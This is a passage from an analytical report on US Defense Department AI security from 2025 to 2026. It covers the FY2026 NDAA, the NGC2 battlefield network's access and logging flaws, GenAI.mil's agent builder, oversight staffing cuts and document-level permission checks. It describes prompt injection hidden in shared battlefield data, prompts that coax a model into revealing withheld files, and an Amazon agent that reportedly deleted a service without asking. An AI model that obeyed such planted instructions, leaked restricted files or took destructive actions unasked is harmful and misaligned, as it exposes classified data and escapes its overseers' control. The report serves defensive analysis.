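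The memorandum leaves the department considerable influence. The department's chief information officer, who is responsible for accelerating software, sits on the committee and helps oversee its staff, and so has a say in the rules that constrain that software. Under the policy that NSPM-12 replaced, the NSA had issued its own binding operational directives. The committee had 90 days to decide which to keep, after which the NSA was to withdraw them.

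A broad clause near the end of the memorandum also bars implementation measures that "impede the conduct or support of" the department's activities. An official could argue that a security requirement that delays an AI agent impedes the mission the agent supports. That reading would undermine much of the memorandum, so the committee would have good reason to resist it.

### AI security in the 2026 defense authorization act

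Congress gave AI security firmer protection in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025. One provision, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the department 180 days to develop and implement a cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must address data leakage, tampering, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. These requirements add a check because an ordinary ATO can miss several of these threats.

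The policy was due in mid-June 2026, and a report to Congress on gaps in AI security was due on August 31. It is unclear whether the department met either deadline. Congress left the detailed standards to the department, which can write them loosely.

Another provision requires a security framework for companies that develop or host the department's AI. The strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems. But the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) also directs the secretary to "weigh the costs of slowing the development and deployment" of AI and to consider US technological leadership. Congress thus wrote part of the competition argument into the security law, but did not say how much delay would justify a weaker requirement.

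Testing standards will take longer. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives June 2027 as the deadline for a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, about 17 months after Hegseth told the CDAO to make 30-day deployment possible. Many models could reach troops before then. Lawfare warned that the framework might also be less focused on safety than the statute suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), the act at least restricts the secretary's ability to eliminate certain red teams in the meantime. These teams attack systems to find their weaknesses.

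The act also pushes authorizing officials to move faster by requiring timelines for authorizing cloud-hosted systems, an appeal process for delayed decisions and written reasons for delays. Carroll considers it the only reform so far that directly changes officials' incentives. The timelines do not bind intelligence officials, so an AI system that needs a second authorization from them could still be delayed.

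A deadline leaves a check in place but may weaken it if officials get no extra staff. They could meet the timeline by reviewing less, or by refusing packages they would previously have helped a company fix. The act requires reports to Congress twice a year on authorizations, denials and the qualifications of the people making the decisions. Those reports could begin to provide the baseline that Carroll could not find. To show whether faster approvals were safe, the department would also need to publish how many serious flaws it found in systems after approving them.

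## The Army command network rated "very high risk"

In September 2025, an Army official rated Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new battlefield data system, "very high risk". The Army had announced the agreement to build it seven weeks earlier. Any user could open all of the system's data, and the system kept no record of what users did. The Army says it fixed most of the problems within weeks. It has since begun extending NGC2 to more of the force.

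### A shared pool of battlefield data

Army units have long used separate computer systems for artillery, supplies and airspace. An officer planning an artillery strike might have to find friendly troops on one system and aircraft on another. NGC2 combines this information in a shared data layer, which soldiers read through apps on tablets and other devices. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian, who led the Army office that plans such systems, told The Washington Times (2025) that the goal was to bring together all the data available on a battlefield and give commanders access to it, with AI helping to manage the volume.

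The July 2025 agreement was worth $99.6 million over 11 months, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025). It went to a team led by Anduril, which makes drones and military software. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* listed Palantir, Microsoft and four other companies as partners. The Army used a type of prototype agreement exempt from the usual federal procurement rules, and one of its contracting officials praised the approach as "completely non-traditional, unbureaucratic".

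Anduril said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after the award. A battalion had already tried an experimental version in March, which gave the team a head start, but eight weeks is still fast for a military network. The company later described a live-fire exercise in Colorado in which soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions with the new system beside crews using the old one. It said the crews with the old system were "struggling with delays" while those with the new one fired "in seconds". Anduril is promoting its own product, but if the difference is even roughly right, delaying the system also puts soldiers at risk.

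### The memorandum of September 5

Gabriele Chiulli was then the chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the authorizing official for the prototype. His internal memo became public about a month after he signed it, when Breaking Defense obtained a copy. Stone (2025) reported its findings for Reuters in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*.

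Chiulli wrote that the Army "cannot control who sees what". Any authorized user could access all applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need, and so could misuse classified information. The system did not log users' actions, so the Army would have had little chance of tracing any misuse.

The Army also couldn't verify that the software was secure. NGC2 hosted third-party applications that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others, still under review, each had more than 200 vulnerabilities to assess. Code scanners often flag safe code, so some of these may have been harmless, but nobody yet knew how many were dangerous.

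Chiulli rated the system "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an adversary could gain "persistent undetectable access" to it. To explain how this had happened, Chiulli wrote that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" or a process for adding them, as quoted in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

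His findings correspond to at least five of the eight safeguards listed at the start:

| What Chiulli found | Safeguard that was missing or incomplete |
|---|---|
| Users could open data regardless of clearance or operational need | 4, need to know |
| Every account could reach every application | 5, least privilege |
| The system did not log what users did | 6, logs |
| Outside applications ran without an Army security assessment | 2, independent testing |
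| An intruder could remain on the system undetected | 8, continued monitoring |

Safeguard 1, a signed authorization, was at least partly working, because a government official with the power to accept or refuse the risk was examining the system. The form of authorization the prototype held at the time is not publicly known. Chiulli also warned of "data spillage", which relates to safeguard 3, the separation of networks by classification. A gateway between two networks offers little protection if people with different clearances can read everything on one of them. The memo did not address safeguard 7, which covers the actions of AI agents, because it was about people.

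The weaknesses resemble those of the Secret network that Manning used, though NGC2 was still a prototype for a single division.

### What the companies and the Army answered

Anduril told Reuters that the memo was "an outdated snapshot, not the current state of the program". The company said it had already addressed the concerns as part of normal development. This is compatible with Chiulli's memo, since the system could have been dangerous on September 5 and much safer by October 3, when Reuters published its story.

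A Palantir spokesperson said that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". That may well be true, since the flaw counts in the memo concern outside applications and Palantir supplied only part of NGC2. But the denial doesn't address the missing access limits and logs, which are faults in how the whole system was assembled and configured. Such faults can exist even if no component has coding errors. Palantir's shares fell 7.5 percent that day, so the company had good reason to separate its product from the rest of the system.

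Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, gave the fullest defense. In a statement quoted in *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025), he said that the Army's streamlined security process had let it quickly help the program office and the vendor with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and put mitigations in place. He told Reuters that the Army had fixed many of the issues within weeks or days, and that he thought only one application still had flaws.

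Garciga also said that the Army might grant a continuous authorization the following week to the Palantir cloud service that NGC2 relied on. That would speed up repairs but make the Army more dependent on monitoring. Chiulli had written a month earlier that the Army could not see what users were doing on the system that ran on that service.

### Skipped controls or a working review?

Chiulli's remark about a rush supports the view that the team skipped controls for speed, though he hedged it with "seems". The controls, limits on access and records of use, were also basic. A team would not naturally leave them until the end, because they become harder to add once every application is built to read everything.

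The Army's software requirements also remained in force. Executive Gov (2025) reported that a February 2025 Army policy required software assurance for all Army systems, with programs reporting the results when they sought authorization. The outside applications were running on NGC2 beside sensitive data before the Army had assessed them, though the team may have planned to do so later.

This also happened four months before Hegseth's AI strategy and its Barrier Removal Board, so neither can have caused it. But he was already pushing for speed in software in March 2025, when he made flexible prototype agreements, like the one Anduril received, the default for many software programs.

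Much also supports Garciga's view that early review worked as intended. Chiulli examined the system seven weeks after the award, when few people depended on it and it was still easy to change. Under a slower program, an assessor might have seen a finished product years later and faced much more pressure to accept it. Chiulli could write bluntly about a prominent project, and his supervisor defended the review in public. His career does not seem to have suffered, since he was the Army's acting chief information officer by October 2026.

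The two views are more compatible than they seem. The team apparently did add software faster than anyone could check it, and the authorizing official caught the problem before the system spread. Whether that counts as a success depends partly on what data NGC2 held during those seven weeks. The Army lost little if it was mostly exercise data, but if it included real intelligence, the review came too late to protect it. No public evidence shows that anyone misused the access, but without logs the Army would have struggled to detect any misuse.

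The speed of the repairs is harder to judge. Army officials said the mitigations allowed an exercise on September 15 to go ahead "without delay", according to dev.ua's *US Army finds critical cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2*. Ten days is enough time to remove a bad application or turn on logging, but it seems short for working out what each person in a division should be able to read, so the Army may have relied on temporary measures at first.

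Comments by Lt. Gen. Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for networks, suggest that this part of the work was unfinished in October. "How do we get attribute-based access control?" he asked at a media roundtable, according to GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2*. With that kind of control, a system decides each request by comparing facts about the person, such as clearance and unit, with labels on the data. Rey was still asking how to label the data. He was describing a goal for Army data generally, so NGC2 may already have had cruder limits.

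### From one division to the whole Army

The program grew quickly after the memo. The 4th Infantry Division tested Anduril's version in a series of exercises in Colorado, while the 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii tested one from Lockheed Martin. In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the common data layer for both, with Palantir as a partner. DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026) reported that this work falls under a ten-year Anduril contract worth up to $20 billion.

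About 10,000 soldiers took NGC2 to the Mojave Desert in July for a ten-day exercise. They liked the live map of friendly units and some of the AI tools, but hardware overheated and connections dropped. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in ice water. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that others kept whiteboard maps as a backup. Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, called the system "ready, but not done".

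The Army announced that it was ready to expand the program anyway. In its press release, *Army leaders* (2026), Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said that the biggest risk to national security was "not moving fast enough". Hegseth had ranked the risks similarly in January. I Corps, headquartered in Washington state, was due to start receiving applications in September. The tentative goal is to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal year 2032.

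Later units will have less time to prepare. Joe Welch, the official in charge of buying the Army's command systems, acknowledged this in August, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. He did not want units to sacrifice readiness for training on new equipment. Setting permissions also takes time, and requires knowing which staff officers need which data. A hurried unit may well give everyone broad access and plan to narrow it later.

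### Evidence of the repairs

Officials have since described much better security. Welch told Axios that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the system. Army Cyber Command spent a year assessing NGC2's defenses alongside the exercises and passed its findings to the developers. In recent testing, monitoring tools detected one application behaving oddly and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether it was compromised. If that account is accurate, the Army can now detect a suspicious application, which is an improvement on September 2025.

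A supplier's description of the approval process supports Welch. *Foundation for Modern Mission Command*, by the planning company Onebrief, describes how outside reviewers checked the company's security test results before the authorizing official approved its application. Onebrief has an interest in making approval sound demanding, but the steps it lists are the ones Chiulli found missing.

These accounts mostly concern applications. Officials have said much less about whether NGC2 now limits what each person can read and records what they open. The findings on access and logging were the more serious ones for enforcing need-to-know, because a secure application can still show a document to a soldier who has no need to see it.

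There is little independent evidence about the program's security. The Government Accountability Office's August audit, *Army Modernization* (2026), examined schedule and costs instead. It also describes a report by the Army's own test command on an exercise in January and February 2026. The testers found progress in every layer of the system but deferred reviewing its vulnerabilities and how well it would survive new threats to future events. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) reports that another exercise in May included cyber and electronic attacks, but gives no results for them.

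Congress also applied some pressure. Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding* reported that the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 withheld half of the program's money until the Army explained its plans for buying, testing and fielding the system. Garbarino (2025) had proposed a similar limit in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* nine days before Chiulli signed the memo, so the limit was not a response to it. His amendment covers resilience and encryption certified by the National Security Agency, but not access limits or logs.

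As of December 2026, no independent assessment confirming the repairs is public. The Army may have good reasons for this, because a detailed report would help attackers, but it could still disclose whether anyone outside the program has retested each of Chiulli's findings. Garciga, who vouched for the repairs, left his post in May 2026.

### What agents would change

NGC2 already included AI tools in 2025, but the memo concerned human users of a data platform. There is no evidence that an AI agent caused or exploited any of the flaws, though agents would make them more dangerous.

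A supply officer might ask an agent which battalions can fight tomorrow. On the system as Chiulli found it, the agent could search intelligence reports and artillery plans as well as fuel records, then summarize the results for people without the right clearance. Without logs, nobody could tell which files the summary came from.

Simpler logins could add to this. Ellis told reporters that an earlier version of the tablet software made soldiers type long passwords repeatedly while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to require only one login and run other security controls in the background. If an agent worked inside that open session, the background controls would need to detect the agent and restrict it more tightly than the soldier.

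Outside applications would also become a route for prompt injection. NGC2 now has more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, all drawing on shared data. An attacker who controlled one of them might hide instructions for an agent in a maintenance record. Quarantining the application would stop it from adding more, but would not remove the instructions already in the data layer.

The Army is also interested in using agents for defense. DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes an exercise in which participants considered agentic tools for protecting the Army's networks, including older and poorly matched systems. Such an agent could notice a strange download much faster than a person could, but it would need good logs and wide access to the network. That access would make its account one of the most valuable for an attacker to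 steal.

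## GenAI.mil: use, training, testing and oversight

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general AI platform, where staff can use commercial language models for unclassified work. The department launched it on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini, for about three million service members, civilians and contractors. In March 2026 it added a tool for building AI agents, and within five weeks staff had built more than 100,000 agents. By then, the department's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, and its independent weapons-testing office had lost a large share of its civilian staff.

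### Growth since December 2025

Most of the usage figures come from Google or from officials' speeches, such as an April speech reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*. The figures don't always agree. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* put the number of agent sessions (one person using one agent once) at 1.1 million by mid-April, but CDO Magazine (2026) gave about 870,000 in late May.

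The September figures conflict as well. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, said 1.7 million people had used the platform, according to Harper's *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (2026). Within two days, Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported more users than that in a single week. Mazol's figure may have been out of date, since it is close to the one Kelley's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026) reported in early July.

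The baseline for measuring GenAI.mil's growth is also doubtful. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said in June that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December, according to DefenseScoop (2026). But an earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, reached 80,000 users within three months of its release in 2024 and eventually 700,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT*. GenAI.mil has clearly grown fast, but much less than a baseline of 80,000 implies.

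Training seems to have lagged far behind use. The website Parameter reported in March that 26,000 employees had completed AI training, about 2 percent of the platform's users at the time. Parameter is a minor outlet, and the total has probably risen since then. It may also leave out people who attended the regular sessions that Google runs with the CDAO (Kelly 2026, *Gemini for Government*). The launch was also abrupt. SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* recounts that users in December complained of having no guidance, and that a pop-up announcing the platform made some wonder whether someone had hacked their computers.

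| Date | People who had used GenAI.mil | Other figures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 1 million | | Kelly |
| March | 1.2 million | 26,000 people trained; 40 million queries | Parameter |
| April | More than 1.2 million | 103,000 agents built | DefenseScoop; Breaking Defense |
| May | 1.3 million | 57 million prompts; 6.9 million documents uploaded | CDO Magazine |
| June | 1.5 million | | DefenseScoop |
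| July | Almost 1.7 million | | Kelley |
| September | 1.7 million, or over 2 million in one week | About 500,000 people using it almost daily | Harper; Graham |

Michael said GenAI.mil could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026). Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. The platform may also have improved security. Emilia Probasco, a former Pentagon official quoted by SOAA, thought some staff had probably been using AI on their home computers before they had an approved tool.

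Jacob Glassman, a senior research official, told the April audience that the department had lost "some really, really good people" through its resignation program while the war with Iran added work. He said leaders were encouraging employees to use the platform and that "they're pressurized to use it".

### How the agent builder works

Google's Agent Designer, the tool for building agents, requires no programming. A supply sergeant who wants help with a weekly report could describe the task, answer the tool's questions, and upload a template and some old reports. The tool then writes an agent that can draft the next report in several steps, and the sergeant can share the agent with the rest of the unit. Breaking Defense reported that some of the most popular agents draft reports on lessons learned or estimates of what an operation will require. Others describe images or analyze financial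 data.

These agents seem to have fairly limited access to data. CDO Magazine described a platform that works from documents users supply, saved chats and the web. AI CERTs, a training vendor whose account is hard to confirm, reports that some connectors to other data sources are switched off and that agents' memory features are disabled until compliance reviews finish. The Department of War's official notice, *Launch of Agent Designer*, says agents can "ingest various data sources" but does not list them. If agents can read only what someone gives them, they cannot search a whole database on their own, which makes need-to-know easier to protect than with an agent that has all its user's permissions.

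Security then depends largely on what people upload and share. A shared agent might show its builder's files to colleagues who don't need to see them. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) warned users of the earlier chatbot that data can become more sensitive when combined in an AI system, sometimes enough to be classified. Gregory Touhill, a retired Air Force general who directs cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, said of information in the wrong system that "it's not like you can back away and wipe it clean", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*.

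It is unclear whether anyone other than the builder reviews an agent before colleagues start using it. The official notice promotes sharing agents "for immediate deployment", which does not suggest that they must first be approved. AI CERTs mentions mandatory human review before an agent runs but does not specify who does it. Users are supposed to check an agent's drafts before submitting them, but that check depends on their attention and knowledge of the subject.

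The department could hardly have reviewed every agent closely. Staff built about 3,000 a day in the first weeks, and reviewing each for ten minutes would have taken about 17,000 hours in total. It could more easily review the few that thousands of people use. The average agent had been used only about 11 times by mid-April, so many were probably experiments that their builders soon abandoned.

Officials cite the platform's Impact Level 5 (IL5) authorization as proof of security. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reported that the platform's agents are also authorized at IL5. The authorization covers the storage of sensitive unclassified data, and it limits the possible damage because nobody should put classified files on the platform. But it doesn't establish that an agent copies the right numbers, or that everyone in a unit should see the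 files it uses.

### The Army's block on NIPRGPT

The Army did not accept an IL5 authorization as sufficient for NIPRGPT, a chatbot the Air Force Research Laboratory released in June 2024. Staff across the department could use it on the unclassified network, but the Army blocked it on its own networks in April 2025. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, called it "great for training" but said that "the security posture wasn't where we felt comfortable", according to Breaking Defense's *Army upgrades policy, technology to secure GenAI* (2025). He was particularly worried about personal information and sensitive contract data. Gabriele Chiulli, who rated the NGC2 command network "very high risk" five months later, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the Army wanted guardrails for "doing AI for real".

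The Air Force had a reasonable defense in its FAQ, which lists the IL5 authorization, independent security assessments, tests by a certified red team, and logs of all interactions. The Air Force also told users not to enter personal information, health records or export-controlled data. Garciga's concern about personal information therefore suggests either that people were ignoring the ban or that the Army wanted a tool that could handle such data. Security may not have been the Army's only reason to move people off the Air Force's chatbot, because the Army had a competing product, which went online in May.

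The Army later adopted GenAI.mil as its preferred platform, as did the Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force. The Army did not necessarily lower its standards by doing so. Garciga had argued that commercial companies were already putting a lot of work into security and record-keeping, and that the government did not need to repeat it. But with all five services on one platform, any one of them is less likely to review it skeptically and refuse to use it.

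The switch from NIPRGPT was hurried. The Air Force shut it down on December 31, 2025, three weeks after GenAI.mil's launch and months earlier than planned. DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31* reported that users received little guidance and no tool to export their files. The memo announcing the shutdown did not clearly explain what would happen to the data they left behind, though a spokesperson said the Air Force was finishing a plan for it.

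GenAI.mil's next models took much longer to arrive. The department announced ChatGPT for the platform on February 9, 2026, and OpenAI expected it in early July, according to *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026). It became available on August 31, after the months of security testing that Tucker reported. That day, an official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed". The reason for the two-month delay after early July is not public.

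### Cuts to the weapons-testing office

The Pentagon had already reduced its capacity for independent testing. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops receive them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and to end its contractor support within seven days. His memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), cited an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He argued that these functions made it harder to deploy the best weapons quickly, and projected that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year.

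MeriTalk's *DOD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office* reports that the department also wanted to return the office to the role Congress gave it and to show more trust in the military services. This is a serious argument, because the services run their own tests and a second layer of review can duplicate their work. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes.

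The size of the cut depends on the starting count. The office had 126 authorized civilian positions, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Reports at the time, such as Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), put the total staff at 94. GAO's table by unit adds up to 89 civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. The table probably omits units that the office had abolished.

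The number of weapons programs on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the programs that left the list had finished testing, and the department had canceled others. But staff told GAO that they each now oversaw more programs, some in fields they did not know well. Stopping a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

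Hegseth defended the general tradeoff in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, he would accept more mistakes in buying weapons so that troops would not have to fight without them. But operational testing is one of the main ways to discover operational risk. GAO concluded that the cuts made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

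The cuts probably made little direct difference to GenAI.mil, because DOT&E oversees weapons, not office software. They matter more for AI in weapons and command systems. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that the office eliminated a directorate whose work included emerging technologies. But its cybersecurity assessment program, which fell from ten positions to five, recovered to nine, according to GAO.

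### The responsible-AI office

The CDAO's Responsible AI Division has a more direct role in overseeing AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on October 14, 2026, the division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring, and also to speed up adoption and streamline policy barriers. These goals can be compatible, since people are more willing to use a tool that someone has tested properly. But the division is part of the CDAO, which leaders judge largely by how fast it delivers AI.

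A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI positions, including an ethicist. The division had filled three of them by February 2026 (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a restructuring (Bot Mutiny, *Pentagon Responsible AI*, 2026). By contrast, the CDAO set up a task force to accelerate the use of GenAI.mil, and by July the task force was helping units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, 2026).

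The Responsible AI Working Council, where different parts of the department discuss such problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four parts of the department told GAO that they had problems during those months that the council could have helped with. Air Force officials, for example, were building their own oversight structure and struggled to find out how others had done it.

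As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete. GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department in summer 2025, before GenAI.mil existed, asking each about one use of AI. Four had not identified operational risks for that use, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*. Ten cases are too few to represent the department. The Marine Corps also reported that it lacked Responsible AI tools in classified settings, where the department plans to put more commercial models.

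The department's inventory listed only 378 uses of AI in February 2026, though officials thought the true number was higher. Two months later, staff had built more than 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil alone. An inventory may reasonably count the whole platform as one use, but overseers then can't tell from it that one agent drafts award citations and another estimates what an operation needs.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email. Both recommendations remained open in late October, and GAO gave no completion date.

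Hegseth's 2026 push for speed cannot explain all of this, because the council stopped meeting before he took office and the division had had since 2023 to fill its posts. Other people in the CDAO also check AI. Robert Malpass, a deputy head of the office, praised a test and evaluation team for working "tirelessly" on the safety and reliability of AI workflows. The vacancies show a shortage in one division, and nobody has published how many people test AI across the department.

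### How schedule pressure weakens safety

Accident research offers some predictions about what happens when work speeds up but checks do not. *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997), by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, proposed an influential model in which an organization fails financially if it spends too much, exhausts its staff if it demands too much work, and has an accident if it takes too many risks. Managers demand efficiency to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways to work to avoid exhaustion. Both pressures push the organization toward an accident, even though nobody decides to be unsafe. Extra layers of protection can hide this drift because skipping one check has no visible effect while the others still work.

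Rasmussen's model predicts that informal checks on GenAI.mil will weaken before anyone waives a rule. A team that has lost staff and has a report due to Congress will read each AI draft a little less carefully if the last few were fine. They will upload a whole folder because picking out the three relevant files takes time. The department could test this prediction by tracking how long people spend on drafts before sending them and how many files the average agent holds.

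The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) examined an accident in which people did notice the danger. Insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's wing during its January 2003 launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights that landed safely, so NASA had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem. Managers were also working toward a fixed date for a space station launch, and some had a screensaver that counted down to it. The board thought the date might have begun to influence their decisions.

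Columbia's engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit but did not get them. They had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally someone would have had to prove that it was safe. NASA's safety staff also depended on funding from the programs they were supposed to check.

A similar failure on GenAI.mil would start with ignored warnings. Someone would report that a shared agent was showing people the wrong files, managers would fix that agent and treat the problem as routine, and safety staff would lack the standing to insist on a wider review. Some of the conditions for this already exist. The Responsible AI Division belongs to the office that promotes adoption, and Hegseth's data-release rule requires anyone who objects to a release to justify the objection. Competition with China can also create pressure to proceed, as NASA's launch date did, but with no end date. Andrew Mapes,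 then the CDAO's acting principal deputy, called AI a "race" in April and said that the military did not have "the luxury" of a deliberate approach.

Neither Rasmussen's model nor the inquiry can show how close the Pentagon is to a serious failure. The model is qualitative and can fit almost any accident in hindsight, and a badly drafted travel form is far less dangerous than a hole in a wing. The long wait for ChatGPT also suggests the department can resist pressure when a specific team has the authority to delay a launch.

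### Less oversight and evidence of harm

Military Times pointed out that GAO's work on the test office identified a greater risk of undetected faults but no weapon that had reached troops with one. Similarly, the vacancies in the Responsible AI Division mean fewer people are looking for AI problems, but they are not evidence that GenAI.mil has caused any.

In April, Breaking Defense described how agents can go wrong, using examples from outside the Pentagon. In one, an Amazon agent called Kiro was supposed to upgrade a software service but reportedly deleted it without asking anyone, causing a 13-hour outage. The disputed Accenture case involved a Pentagon network, but the employee allegedly connected that network to a personal account with a different company's agent, not to GenAI.mil.

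The lack of GenAI.mil incidents among these examples is only weak evidence that the platform is safe. A deleted service causes an outage that everyone notices, but if a shared agent shows someone a personnel file, that person may not realize they shouldn't have it, and the file's owner may never find out. Three of the ten respondents in GAO's survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their AI system's output after deployment. Officials often publicize how many people use GenAI.mil and how many agents they have built, but the number of agents administrators have had to shut down, and why, would be much better evidence of whether the checks are working.

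## Frontier AI models on classified networks

GenAI.mil's agents mostly work from unclassified files that staff give them. On a classified network, an agent could search everything its user has permission to open, so access rules matter much more there. Anthropic's Claude was one of the first commercial models on these networks, under a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies. Anthropic was not among them, because the department had designated it a supply chain risk two months earlier.

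### Need to know when the reader is an agent

Network permissions are usually looser than the need-to-know rule allows, because nobody has time to decide file by file what each person needs. This has done limited harm partly because people also lack the time to read most of what they can open.

Suppose an intelligence analyst has permission to open 400,000 files and opens 60 a day, mostly on one subject. In a year of 250 working days, the analyst opens 15,000 files, less than 4 percent of the total. Working hours limit what this analyst sees much more than permissions do.

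Now suppose the analyst gets an agent with the same permissions. For each question, the agent searches an index of all 400,000 files and passes the 40 closest matches to the model. If the analyst asks 30 questions a day, the agent can open as many as 1,200 files, 20 times as many as the analyst did. The permissions are the same, but the analyst's limited time no longer protects the other files.

Mistakes in the permissions also become more serious. Suppose an administrator has left 400 of the files open to the wrong people. An analyst opening files at random would come across one roughly every 17 working days, and an analyst who kept to one subject might never see any. The agent could find them the first time someone asked about their subject, and it might quote them to an analyst who did not know they should have been closed.

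A reasonable reply to all this is that an agent can read a file without any person learning what is in it. If the agent opens 40 files and uses two, nobody has learned what was in the other 38. An agent might even protect secrets better than the present system does, for example by telling an analyst how many tankers are in a port without showing the report that reveals how the United States found out. The 9/11 Commission similarly asked agencies to write reports that most people could read without learning the sources.

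Giving the model every file and telling it to withhold what the analyst should not see works only if the model does so reliably. A user may find a prompt that gets it to reveal more, or an outsider may have hidden instructions in one of the files. Checking permissions before any text reaches the model is therefore much safer.

### Checking permissions for each document

Retrieval is the design that fits existing access rules best. German (2026), in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, described how companies build it for defense and intelligence agencies. With a permission check for each document, it works like this:

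1. Staff convert files into searchable text and put them in a secure library, along with a record of who may open each one.
2. A user asks a question, and the system searches only the files that this user may open.
3. The system passes the best matches to a commercial model running on secure servers.
4. The model writes an answer from them.
5. The system erases the question and answer when the session ends, so that neither becomes training data.

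In German's example, an analyst who works on Iraq has a library with only the documents for her tasks. If she asks about secret sources in China, the system finds nothing, because the library has no such documents and the model never trained on any.

One drawback is that files must be converted before anyone can search them. German reported that one company, Unstructured, does this for everything from handwritten field notes to unusual classified file formats. Someone also has to keep the permissions current. Each question takes a little longer to answer than it would with a model that answers from its training, though for most office work the delay hardly matters.

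The loss of usefulness is more serious. If a militia in Iraq starts buying Chinese drones, the agent working on Iraq cannot connect its reports with those in the China library. The analyst may never know to ask for the China reports, which was the commission's complaint about need to know. An agency could have the system alert a supervisor when a closed library contains something relevant, but in some cases even the alert would reveal a secret.

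Retrieval also enforces the labels on files even when those labels are wrong. Lawrence reported that the October memo on using AI to classify information blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction". If the labels are unreliable, a system could check every document perfectly and still show people the wrong ones. Broad permissions, like those in the example of the 400,000 files, create the same problem. Giving an agent its own, narrower account would help, because the system could check each document against the agent's task as well as the user's clearance.

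### Training on classified data

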